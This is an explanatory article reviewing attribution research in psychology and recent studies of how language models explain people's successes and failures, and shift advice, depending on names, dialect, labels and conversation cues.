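# How Identity Cues Change Language Models' Explanations of Success and Failure, and What This Means for Healthcare, Hiring and Law

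## How people explain success and failure, and why group identity matters

An attribution is the cause a person gives for an outcome. Suppose two students, Daniel and Aisha, both score 91 per cent on the same mathematics exam. Their teacher attributes Daniel's mark to talent and Aisha's to an easy exam. Nothing in their work supports the different explanations, but they affect what happens next, because Daniel seems ready for the advanced class and Aisha seems to need to retake the exam first.

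Psychologists have studied explanations like these for most of a century. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now explain outcomes too. A manager may ask one to draft an appraisal, or a student may ask one why an application failed. The worry is that the model will attribute one person's success to talent and another's to luck when only the name differs. A name is an identity cue, meaning anything in the text that states or suggests a person's group. Pronouns, dialect and postcodes are others. Researchers who test models for this effect took their categories, and many of their expectations, from studies of people.

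### Causes in the person and causes in the situation

In the 1930s, Fritz Heider began to study how people explain behaviour. Psychoanalysis and behaviourism dominated psychology at the time, and neither gave conscious thought much importance. According to Macmillan's *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, a textbook chapter, Heider developed a "common sense" psychology, an account of how ordinary people understand the people and events in their lives. Its central distinction, still used today, is between internal causes, which lie in the person, such as effort or a character trait, and external causes, which lie in the situation. If a software project misses its deadline, "the lead engineer was careless" is an internal explanation and "the supplier went bankrupt" is an external one.

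Bernard Weiner applied Heider's distinction between person and situation to achievement and identified four main causes: ability, effort, task difficulty and luck. He compared them on three dimensions. Locus is whether the cause lies in the person or the situation, stability is whether it will still be there next time, and controllability is whether the person can change it at will. The table gives the usual classification, following an article by the behavioural scientist Odessa Hamilton in the *LSE Business Review*.

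| Cause | Locus | Stability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Internal | Stable | Not controllable |
| Effort | Internal | Unstable | Controllable |
| Task difficulty | External | Stable | Not controllable |
| Luck | External | Unstable | Not controllable |

A teacher may attribute a student's failed exam to low effort or low ability. Both causes are internal to the student, but they lead to different predictions. Effort can change before the next exam, so a teacher who blames low effort may set stricter deadlines and expect a better mark. Weiner's scheme treats ability as stable, so a teacher who blames low ability expects another failure and may move the student to a lower class. People also hold a student responsible more readily for work she chose not to do than for a talent she lacks, because effort is controllable.

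Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation*, separated ability ("can") from effort ("try") and used a simulated teaching task to test whether the two explanations change how people reward and punish. Hamilton and Lordan (2023), in *Ability or luck*, a systematic review of 16 papers, describe an experiment in which 29 master's students thought promotion appropriate only when an employee's success came from ability.

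Critics of Weiner's scheme object that people do not think about life outcomes in four categories. Hamilton and Lordan accept this criticism but still use the categories so that they can compare studies that otherwise have little in common.

### Skill, luck and gender

The best-known result in this field comes from a 1974 experiment by Kay Deaux and Tim Emswiller. Observers judged either a man or a woman, and both had performed equally well. When the task was traditionally masculine, observers tended to see the man as skilled and the woman as lucky.

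The usual explanation is based on observers' expectations. When observers expect a man to succeed at a mechanical task, they attribute his success to something stable, his ability. When they expect a woman to fail at the same task, they look for a special reason for her success, such as luck. Attributing her success to luck also lets them keep their original expectation, because a lucky result doesn't help predict her next attempt.

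The effect is smaller than its reputation suggests. *He's skilled, she's lucky* (Swim and Sanna, 1996), which pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, found most support for the idea about expectations on masculine tasks. Hamilton and Lordan describe the effects in the meta-analysis as small. The strength of every result except those for effort also depended on how researchers had measured the causes. Some experiments ask people to divide a circle into four slices, one for each cause. A bigger slice for luck leaves less room for the other causes, so one real difference can look like several.

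Hamilton and Lordan searched papers from 1970 to 2020. Of the 12 studies they found on gender, only two showed observers putting women's success down to luck more than men's. In another, female managers who read personnel files for a David or a Joan credited women's success to ability more than men's. Deaux and Emswiller's experiment is not among the 12. In an article for a general audience, Hamilton writes that female success is typically put down to luck, a much stronger claim than two studies in 12 support. Hamilton and Lordan warn that the count doesn't prove the bias has gone, because people may have learned to hide a view they still hold.

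A more recent experiment did find a gap. In *Men have ability, women are lucky* (Disher, Guerra and Haeffel, 2021), US adults read short stories about a character with a man's or a woman's name who forms a belief, such as an ecologist who thinks she has spotted a particular ground squirrel. The character was plainly right, plainly wrong, or right despite a complication that could easily have led to a mistake. The 358 participants in the final analysis rated men and women as equally knowledgeable. But on a scale from 0 (ability) to 100 (luck), they gave an average of 58 for female names and 50 for male names. The name accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in these ratings. The plot mattered far more, with an average of 68 for the complicated stories and 43 for those in which the character was plainly right.

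Disher and colleagues had recorded in advance a prediction that the luck gap would appear only in the complicated, ambiguous stories, but it appeared in all three kinds. This fits poorly with the view that bias needs ambiguity, which Heilman and Haynes (2005) support in the case of teamwork. They argue that a joint product on a traditionally male task can hide who did what, which lets observers discount the woman's share. Both findings may hold, because a story about a squirrel sighting is very different from a group project. Disher and colleagues' experiment is weakened by how they excluded readers. They dropped everyone who failed a comprehension question, and readers failed more often when the character was a woman (81 per cent answered correctly, against 89 per cent for a man). The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than the names they read.

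### Race and the "ultimate attribution error"

Thomas Pettigrew coined the phrase "ultimate attribution error" in 1979 for a pattern in how people explain the successes and failures of members of other groups. They blame an outsider's failure on something about the person, but attribute an outsider's success to luck, an easy task or some other reason that leaves their view of the group intact. They explain the successes and failures of their own group's members more kindly. Miles Hewstone's 1990 narrative review found that people do tend to favour their own group in this way, but it did not estimate the average size of the effect.

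In a South African study, 136 white managers assessed performance records for 30 subordinates, four of them Black. One Black and one white employee had identical good records. On average, the managers rated ability as a cause at 4.86 for the Black employee and 6.10 for the white employee, and luck at 8.08 and 5.51, respectively. When the records were identically poor, the managers gave more weight to internal causes for the Black employee. Hamilton and Lordan, who report the study, do not give the rating scale, so the direction of these gaps is more informative than their size.

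In an American experiment from the same review, 120 students read about a highly successful 27-year-old banker who was a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, depending on the version. They attributed the white man's success more to ability and less to luck than the success of the other three. The effects of race and gender were not simply additive.

All seven race studies in the review found that race affected explanations, but the effect did not always disadvantage Black people. In one simulation, subordinates in successful teams gave Black leaders more credit for ability than they gave white leaders. In another experiment, 116 white male students watched people guess what was on hidden cards. Students with strongly ethnocentric views gave successful Black performers less credit for ability than they gave successful white performers, while students with weakly ethnocentric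 views gave Black performers more.

How people explain someone's performance also depends on how well they know that person. In a study of 748 American managers, supervisors rated the causes of each manager's performance on a five-point scale. Ability averaged 4.10 for Black managers and 4.24 for white managers, and race differences shrank as the supervisor and the manager got to know each other. This is relevant to language models, which often have only a few lines of information about a person.

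Twelve of the 16 papers in the review used American samples, many relied on students, and the most recent is from 2009. The papers help identify what to look for in a model, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect should be.

### Explaining oneself and explaining others

According to the actor–observer asymmetry, people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by character. A student might say that he failed because the test was unfair, but that his classmate failed because she did not study. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an attribution benchmark for language models, presents this asymmetry as an established finding.

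The evidence for this asymmetry is much weaker than that. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bertram Malle pooled the published studies and found an average effect of zero after correcting for possible publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The average combined two opposite patterns. People gave more internal explanations for other people's behaviour than for their own when the outcome was bad, and the reverse when it was good.

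This resembles ordinary self-flattery. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases*, which covered 69 studies and 10,515 athletes in competitive sport, Allen, Robson and colleagues found that athletes tended to credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on outside causes. When testing a model, it is therefore useful to analyse successes and failures separately, since effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

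### How a model's answer becomes a number

A language model produces text in small pieces, or tokens, each about the size of a short word. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula known as the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for token $i$, and $p_i$ is its probability. To study attribution, a researcher can describe Aisha's exam result, list four causes under the letters A to D, and read off the probability of each letter. The researcher then rescales the four probabilities so that they add up to one. If the developer provides only the model's written answers, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. Raj and colleagues used the probabilities of four such options, which for a success were high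 effort, high ability, an easy task and good luck.

The figures below are invented, but they show why all four matter.

| Cause of the high mark | Daniel | Aisha |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| High ability | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Easy task | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Good luck | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The internal causes add up to 0.75 for both students, so a measure that compares only internal with external causes would show no difference. But the most likely answer for Daniel is that he is gifted, while for Aisha it is that she works hard, and in Weiner's scheme those explanations lead to different expectations. The figures also have the same drawback as the circle with four slices, because each student's figures must add up to one, so raising the figure for one cause lowers the figure for at least one other.

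Daniel's and Aisha's descriptions form a matched pair, two inputs that differ only in the identity cue. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used a similar design to test 20 language models for biases such as anchoring, in which a recently mentioned number pulls an answer towards it. They wrote control and treatment versions of each question with one planned difference, filled the shared blanks with the same words, and sent the versions to the model separately so that neither answer could influence the other.

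The two versions of a question in a matched pair differ only in the identity cue, a name, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from that cue. A single difference is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The researcher has to run each version repeatedly to measure how much its answers vary when the wording stays the same.

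A model's sensitivity to identity cues is separate from whether its explanations are correct. An exam mark alone doesn't show why either student did well, so the model could be wrong about Daniel, Aisha or both. A model that gives the same explanation for both names may also be wrong every time, for example if it attributes every failed exam to low ability. To test correctness, the researcher has to put the cause into the text, for instance by adding that the exam was unusually hard and that Aisha solved every problem with full working. "Easy task" would then be the wrong explanation, even if the name were changed.

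## How a language model learns or guesses who a person is

Unlike Daniel and Aisha's teacher, who has met them both, a language model has only the identity cues in its text. These include names, pronouns, dialect, postcodes, explicit labels such as "a Black woman", and earlier conversations. Researchers who test for bias usually use one cue to represent a whole group. Recent experiments show that using a different cue for the same group can change the size of the gap they find between groups, and sometimes its direction. These experiments measured advice, ratings or the style of a reply, not explanations of success or failure, so they provide only indirect evidence about attribution.

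### The person judged and the person asking

When a manager pastes Aisha's appraisal into a chatbot, Aisha is the subject and the manager is the user. When Aisha asks the chatbot why she missed a promotion, she is both, and the answer may depend on her writing style and earlier messages as well as her name.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that most research on bias has studied how models treat the people they are asked about and has neglected how they treat their users. For example, a model might never reject a Black applicant but still give vaguer career advice to users whose names suggest low status. To test this, they put Chilean names of high or low status before identical requests in Spanish. In employment advice, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, by about half a standard deviation. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote more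 positively to users with low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6-27B showed no significant difference in tone. Across all nine kinds of request, the effects were small and mostly not significant. Abeliuk and colleagues focused on employment because the effects were largest there, so half a standard deviation probably overstates the typical effect.

### Six kinds of cue

An explicit label, such as "the user is a Black man", identifies the group clearly and changes little else in the text. But it is unnatural, because few people state their race before asking about something like a contract. Abeliuk and colleagues note that an open mention of race can also trigger responses learned in safety training, which hide a bias the model would otherwise show.

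Names are more natural, but they suggest several things at once. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, checked what the names in their benchmark suggest. The names almost always conveyed the intended race, but the social class they suggested varied with race. A model that treats Black and white names differently may therefore be responding to class, or to how familiar the names are. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which also considers age and popularity, every model tested favoured popular names and names typical of women, older people and white people, but the most influential attribute differed between models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model's linking a surname to an elite university is not evidence that the surname affects its decisions.

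Sometimes names make no detectable difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Having the model rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did. The same paper also cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's prose can reveal the applicant's group even after the name is deleted.

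Pronouns signal gender but little about class or age. They can also mark someone as non-binary, which a name cannot do reliably. In English, they mostly indicate the gender of the person being discussed rather than the user, because users call themselves "I", which has no gender.

Dialect is a much stronger cue. African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many but not all Black Americans speak, is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. In one experiment, he inserted names into short biographies and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the person. In the other, he had the models judge the writer of a short text in either AAVE or standard English.

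When asked whether a person was hireable, the models answered yes about 3 percentage points more often for Black names than for white names, but about 30 points less often for texts in African American Vernacular English than for the same content in standard English. The two experiments used different texts, so the sizes of the effects are only roughly comparable, but their directions are clearly opposite. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models not to discriminate by name, which is easy to spot, but have not done the same for dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had already found in 2024 that dialect affects models' judgments of criminal defendants.

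Törnberg's questions about self-discipline come closest to attribution because self-discipline resembles effort, but they measure how models rate a trait rather than how they explain a result. The models rated people with Black names as self-disciplined about 6 points less often than people with white names, and writers of AAVE about 15 points less often than writers of standard English.

An earlier conversation can contain all of these cues, along with the user's interests and worries, and chatbots with memory carry this information into later sessions. A postcode can suggest income and ethnicity. Its effect is hard to study because location is sometimes legitimately relevant to the answer (a tenant's rights depend on where she lives), but researchers have studied emergency triage by varying only the postcode.

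### One group, four cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue across 14.8 million prompts. They started with 501 questions in which a user asks for advice about health, salary or the law, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the city. The right answer never depended on race or gender. A salary question, for example, gave the job, city, degree and experience. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a dollar amount.

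The researchers then signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female. They put labels and names into a line of "memory" like the ones chatbots keep about their users. They also used real chats by Black and white Americans as the user's earlier conversations. They used dialect only to signal race, and had GPT-5 nano translate each question into AAVE, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked all 546 components of these translations and corrected two. The three models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, both small and from 2024, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with its reasoning mode off.

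For each question $i$ and cue $c$, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far the cue moved the average answer $\bar{y}$ from the answer without any cue:

$$s_i(c) = \bar{y}_i(c) - \bar{y}_i(\text{no cue})$$

They then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues produce proportional shifts in the same direction on each question.

The shifts varied more with the type of cue than with the user's race. Responses to Black and white users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while responses to one group under different cues correlated at about 0.66. If each cue conveyed only the user's race, two cues for Black users would have produced almost the same shifts, and cues for Black and white users would have produced different ones. Responses correlated at 0.99 across three separate lists of names and at 0.84 between names and labels. Dialect had the lowest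 correlation with the other cues, at 0.49.

A correlation of 0.98 is compatible with unequal treatment. If a model took $2,000 off every salary it recommended to Black users, the correlation would still be perfect. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users for each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for instance, some cues favoured Black users and others white users. Cues also gave opposite gender gaps in eight of the nine combinations.

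Tonneau and colleagues compared each cue with the direction of the gap that most cues agreed on. A single cue disagreed with that majority in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. This doesn't necessarily make the cue wrong, because nobody knows the true direction or whether there is one. Gaps from names and conversations also tended to be close to zero, so some of the disagreements are about differences too small to matter much. Dialect went against the majority in six of the nine combinations for race and conversations did so in five, while names rarely did.

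Random variation does not explain the differences between cues. The researchers ran a sample of GPT-5.2's prompts five times each. The model's average recommended salary ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue condition, but the standard deviation across repeated runs was never more than $676.

### Why cues for the same group disagree

Tonneau and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that some cues suggest a group to the model more strongly than others. They gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess whether the user was Black or white, with "unknown" as a third option. The table shows how often each model guessed "Black" when the prompt had a Black cue. The last column shows how much the cue, for either race, changed the prompt's reading level, in US school grades.

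| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | GPT-5.2 | Change in reading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | +1.6 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | −0.7 |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

Only the labels worked reliably, though they failed about a third of the time for OLMo-2. Without any cue, Llama and OLMo-2 guessed "white" for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". The choice of names also mattered. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 35.6 per cent of prompts when the names came from a list that includes Jadarius and Shaquana, but for only 8.6 per cent when they came from a list that includes Marcus and Tanya.

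The other explanation is that a cue brings more than group membership into the prompt. A pasted conversation makes the text longer and harder to read, while AAVE makes it slightly simpler by the standard readability formula. Dialect also changes how formal the text sounds, and names also signal social class. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, even after the researchers accounted for race. The race the model guessed predicted the answers in seven of the nine, and in those it mattered more than the race the researchers meant to signal. For GPT-5.2, however, the guess predicted its answers only about salaries.

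OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of either other model. The ratios of its average outcomes in AAVE to those in standard English were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. The wording alone seems to have changed the answers, without the model inferring the user's race. However, a model's stated guess is an imperfect guide to its internal workings, and OLMo-2's guesses were poor even when the prompt stated the user's race.

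Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of another model, Gemma-2-9B, released by Google in 2024. This weakened its race and gender stereotypes about professions, but the model could still recognise the groups that names suggest. A model can therefore show less bias and still recognise a group. It can also, apparently, treat a group's language differently without recognising the group.

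The separation matters for removing the bias because an instruction to ignore race may do little if the model is responding to grammar or sentence length.

### What users write about and how they phrase it

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations as the cue in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They took chats by 1,396 people, added a new question to the end of each, on medicine, law, politics, government benefits or salary, and tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. In some of these areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men.

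Most of these differences were shifts in the probability of "yes", which may not change the answer a user sees. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and uncertain answers are the easiest to shift. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so a gap between Black and white users may reflect region rather than race.

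In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and counted the answers the models actually gave. At most 2.5 answers in 50 changed, even between the groups furthest apart. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between groups, but individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

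The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Users who had chatted about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and users who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. Gemma's recommendations to two users who discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average if the users belonged to the same group and by $1,508 if they did not. For users who discussed different topics, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, was also bad at guessing who the users were. For every trait except gender and English proficiency, it did no better than if it had always named the most common group.

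Different groups talk about different topics, however. Younger users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore give one group different advice without identifying who belongs to it. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, but this helped only with political questions. Their study's main weakness, which Kearney and colleagues' study shares, is that the final question was unrelated to the conversation before it. Real users may change the subject less abruptly.

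The phrasing of a request can change a model's response even when the topic stays the same. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct. The first version led to simpler and less formal text, most clearly for emails and job applications. In a further test with GPT-4, adding a typically male or female name for the sign-off had virtually no effect.

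All four models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so the effects may differ in size in current models. The rewritten prompts also contain far more of these features than ordinary requests do. In the real prompts that Van Koevering and Field checked, hedges appeared about 5 per cent of the time and tag questions less than 1 per cent. A simpler email also isn't necessarily worse. Still, the result weakens the case for testing the effect of gender with names alone, because a model that passed such a test could respond quite differently to the way many women write.

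### Is there one "race effect" to find?

Tonneau and colleagues argue that an apparent effect of race or gender is a collection of responses to particular names, grammatical forms and habits of conversation. The overall effect for a group depends on how often its members use each of them. They reject the assumption that a model has a single response to race, which any reasonable cue would reveal. A researcher who tests one cue and reports "racial bias" is making that assumption.

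In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues on seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They found that gaps between groups varied greatly with the cue. Across 24 combinations of a task with race, gender or age, a statement by the user, such as "I am a woman", produced significant gaps in 20, real conversations in nine, and a name in the system prompt (the developer's background instructions) in only one. The answers themselves still correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, because they depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues removed this effect by first subtracting the answer without a cue, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Neither team tested pronouns.

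The effect of age reversed between two studies. The models in Weeber and colleagues' study recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. Kearney and colleagues used real conversations and found that models recommended lower salaries to older users. The two studies also tested different models, so the difference in cues may not fully explain the reversal.

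Explicit labels are still useful because in a matched pair that swaps only "Black" for "white", a model can respond only to the label, whereas a response to AAVE could be a response to race, informality or sentence structure. Labels were also the only cue that models usually recognised in Tonneau and colleagues' study. Those researchers accept that labels isolate the category better than natural cues do, but object that labels are unrealistic. Weeber and colleagues suspect that a model treats "I am a Black woman" as a request to take race and gender into account. If so, labels would exaggerate the gaps that ordinary users encounter. If Abeliuk and colleagues are right to worry about safety training, labels would instead hide gaps.

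The evidence is strong enough to conclude that no single number describes how a model responds to race or gender. Group membership may still matter, because a model's guess about a person's race predicted many of the model's answers. That link could have another cause, though, since the prompts that lead a model to guess "Black" may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Swapping the name Daniel for Aisha can show that a model responds differently to the two names. To conclude that it responds to gender rather than religion, ethnicity or class, researchers need to get the same result with other cues that vary gender.

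## Measuring whose success is credited and whose failure is blamed

Raj and colleagues measured how a model explains an outcome, whereas most experiments with identity cues measure what it advises, rates or decides. They told a model that someone had succeeded or failed, offered it four possible causes and recorded the probability it gave to each. They released a first version in May 2025 and published a revised one in July 2026 in *Findings of the ACL*, a refereed series on language technology. Their benchmark is the closest published test of the case of Daniel and Aisha, whose teacher explains their identical marks differently.

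### How the benchmark works

Raj and colleagues started with 400 one-sentence templates, which GPT-4o drafted and two graduate students checked. The templates describe 20 successes and 20 failures in each of ten areas: education, sports, healthcare, the workplace, art and leisure, technology, media, economics, law and policy, and the environment. For example, a person wins a national mathematics competition in one success and doesn't qualify for it in the matching failure.

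The researchers put a name and a group label, such as "a Black person", into each template. The labels covered 15 nationalities, six racial groups and six religions. Each group had five men's and five women's names, which signalled gender, the fourth dimension. Including the versions that involve a second person, there were about 140,000 prompts.

In the healthcare sentences, the person is always someone providing care, such as a doctor who diagnoses a rare disease or overlooks an allergy. In the law and policy sentences, the person is a lawyer, legislator or adviser. The results therefore concern how a model explains a doctor's or lawyer's performance, and are only weak evidence of how it would explain a patient's illness or a defendant's crime.

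The model had to choose one of four causes. For the mathematics competition, they were roughly these:

| Cause | She won because she... | She failed because she... |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | practised for months | spent too little time practising |
| Ability | has a natural gift for mathematics | struggled with the concepts |
| Task difficulty | found the questions easy for someone at her level | faced unusually hard questions, beyond her level |
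| Luck | got questions she had recently studied | got none of the topics she had prepared |

Raj and colleagues tested Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so the researchers could read the probabilities directly. Aya and Llama date from late 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the findings describe how an earlier generation explained success and failure.

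### One score for credit and blame

Raj and colleagues reduced the four probabilities to a single number, the internal–external score:

$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

Suppose Aisha wins the competition, and the model gives effort a probability of 0.55, ability 0.25, an easy task 0.12 and good luck 0.08. The internal causes add up to 0.80 and the external ones to 0.20, so the score d is 0.60. It ranges from −1, when the model gives all the probability to external causes, to +1, when it gives all of it to internal ones. A score of 0 means the model gives half to each.

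A high score means that the model attributes the outcome to the person, crediting effort or talent for a success and blaming laziness or lack of talent for a failure. A model that favoured Daniel would therefore score him higher than Aisha when both succeed and lower when both fail.

### Adding a second person or an observer

People often compare candidates or classmates, so Raj and colleagues also tested whether adding a second person to the prompt changes the model's explanation. They used three settings. In the first, the prompt describes one person. In the second, two people have the same kind of outcome, and the model explains each separately. In the third, an observer gives an opinion about why the person succeeded or failed, and the model then chooses a cause itself.

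The attribution shift is the person's score alone minus her score when someone else is present:

$$\Delta d = d_{\text{alone}} - d_{\text{with another person}}$$

If Aisha's win scores 0.60 when she appears alone and 0.45 when Daniel also wins, the shift is +0.15, which means the model gives her less credit when she appears with Daniel. If both had failed, the same shift would mean the model blamed her less. A negative shift means more credit for a success or more blame for a failure.

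In the first version of the paper, Raj and colleagues used Δd for a different subtraction, one person's score minus the other's. If Daniel scored 0.60 and Aisha 0.45 in the same prompt, Δd would again be +0.15, but would mean that the model gave Daniel more credit than Aisha. The revised version keeps this measure in an appendix under a slightly different name.

The newer definition doesn't separate the effect of the second person's identity from the effects of adding a comparison and lengthening the prompt. If Aisha's score drops by 0.15 whether she is paired with Daniel or Fatima, the presence of a second person is enough to explain the drop. Only a drop that varied with the partner would point to identity. The benchmark allows this check because it pairs every group with every other group of the same kind.

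The observer setting separates the two influences better. One version gives the model only the observer's opinion, for instance that Aisha got lucky, and the other also states the observer's group. Comparing the model's answers across the two versions shows whether it gives more weight to an opinion from, say, a white observer than to the same opinion from a Black one.

### How the three models explained outcomes

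The models' explanations differed greatly, whatever the person's identity. In Raj and colleagues' tests, Aya attributed both success and failure mainly to task difficulty and luck, and least to ability. Qwen and Llama cited effort most and task difficulty least, although Qwen also used luck to explain failures. Llama consistently attributed success more to effort than to ability.

Aya is the smallest of the three, so size might explain the contrast. But the models also come from different companies, so Raj and colleagues ran the benchmark on three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller models tended to give external causes, and the largest tended to give internal ones. The smallest gave external causes more for failures than for successes, while the largest did the reverse, which is harsher on the people being described. These three models belong to different releases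 (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so their training may differ as well as their size. The trend was similar for race, religion and nationality, which suggests that it reflects how the models explain outcomes in general and has little to do with bias between groups.

Explanations also varied by area. The models tended to attribute success in healthcare, education, sports and the workplace to effort. For failures in education, technology and the environment, Aya mostly chose task difficulty, while Qwen and Llama chose both effort and task difficulty. Some of this variation probably comes from the templates. In one, a person is promoted "for outstanding performance", which is already an internal cause. In another, a person forgets to submit an essay, and bad luck would be an odd explanation for that.

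When a second person was present, Aya and Llama shifted towards internal causes for both success and failure, while Qwen shifted towards external causes for success and internal causes for failure. Raj and colleagues conclude that pairing reduces credit for success and increases blame for failure. Only Qwen's results fit both parts of that conclusion, because Aya and Llama gave people more credit for success when a second person was present.

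The observer's identity had some of its strongest effects in healthcare and the workplace, for both successes and failures. Its effects also stood out for successes in education and in law and policy, and for failures in art and leisure, sports, and technology. The observer's group mattered more when the observer attributed the outcome to task difficulty or luck than when they attributed it to effort or ability. If this carried over to practice, a manager's remark that an employee "got lucky" could affect a model's draft appraisal differently depending on what the model knew about the manager.

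Raj and colleagues contradict themselves on which models are most sensitive to the observer's identity. In one passage, they say the larger models are more sensitive, because adding the observer's identity clearly changes Qwen's and Llama's scores but barely changes Aya's. In a later passage, they say Aya reacts most strongly when the person has succeeded, followed by Qwen and then Llama, and that both Aya and Llama react strongly when the person has failed. Both passages describe results for race, and Raj and colleagues don't reconcile them, so it remains unclear from their work whether larger models are more or less sensitive to the observer's identity.

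### Do marginalised groups get less credit and more blame?

Raj and colleagues summarise their results for individuals as showing that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. Some details support this. When two people succeeded, Qwen attributed the success of East Asian people to external causes much more than that of other groups. In the same setting, white people's successes tended to get internal explanations.

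Other results do not fit the pattern. In the first version, Raj and colleagues report that Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women got more internal explanations than men from the same groups. White and Black men both got mostly external explanations for their successes. The models often blamed people for their own failures if they were Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean, a list that does not match any familiar ranking of privilege.

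The results for pairs of people are just as mixed. Aya and Llama explained both the successes and the failures of Black, white and Hispanic people by internal causes, regardless of the other person's group. Qwen and Llama favoured Sikhs and Buddhists when explaining success. The models gave more internal explanations for white people's failures across several areas, which Raj and colleagues acknowledge runs against real-world power relations. The models gave fewer for East Asian people's failures.

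The results for white and East Asian people suggest another pattern. White people got more credit for success and more blame for failure, while East Asian people got less of both. A model that behaves this way treats members of some groups as more responsible for their outcomes, good and bad, than members of others. This is also unequal treatment, but it isn't a bias against only one group, because the group it disadvantages depends on the outcome being explained. An employer who used the model to explain promotions would disadvantage East Asian staff, and one who used it to explain missed targets would disadvantage white staff.

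Most of the differences are small. In the first version, the charts of Raj and colleagues' scores for individuals use scales fitted to the data. For Aya in healthcare, the scale runs from about -0.08 to 0.08 for successes and from about -0.23 to 0.23 for failures. Since the four probabilities add up to one, a score of 0.08 means that internal causes get 54 per cent of the probability and external causes get 46 per cent. For Qwen, the first version also gives figures for mixed pairs of a man and a woman from different racial groups, in six combinations of area and outcome, and none of these gaps is larger than 0.08. A gap of that size could still matter in a system that writes millions of appraisals, but few readers would notice it in a single answer.

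The benchmark also changes the name and the group label together. James is "a white person" and Darius is "a Black person". Raj and colleagues could have varied only the name or only the label to find out which one the model was responding to. The names are an unreliable cue for gender, too. Yuki, Li, Pema and Amrit each appear on both the men's and the women's list for their group, so only a pronoun could indicate whether Pema was a man or a woman.

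### Why a significant score is not evidence of bias

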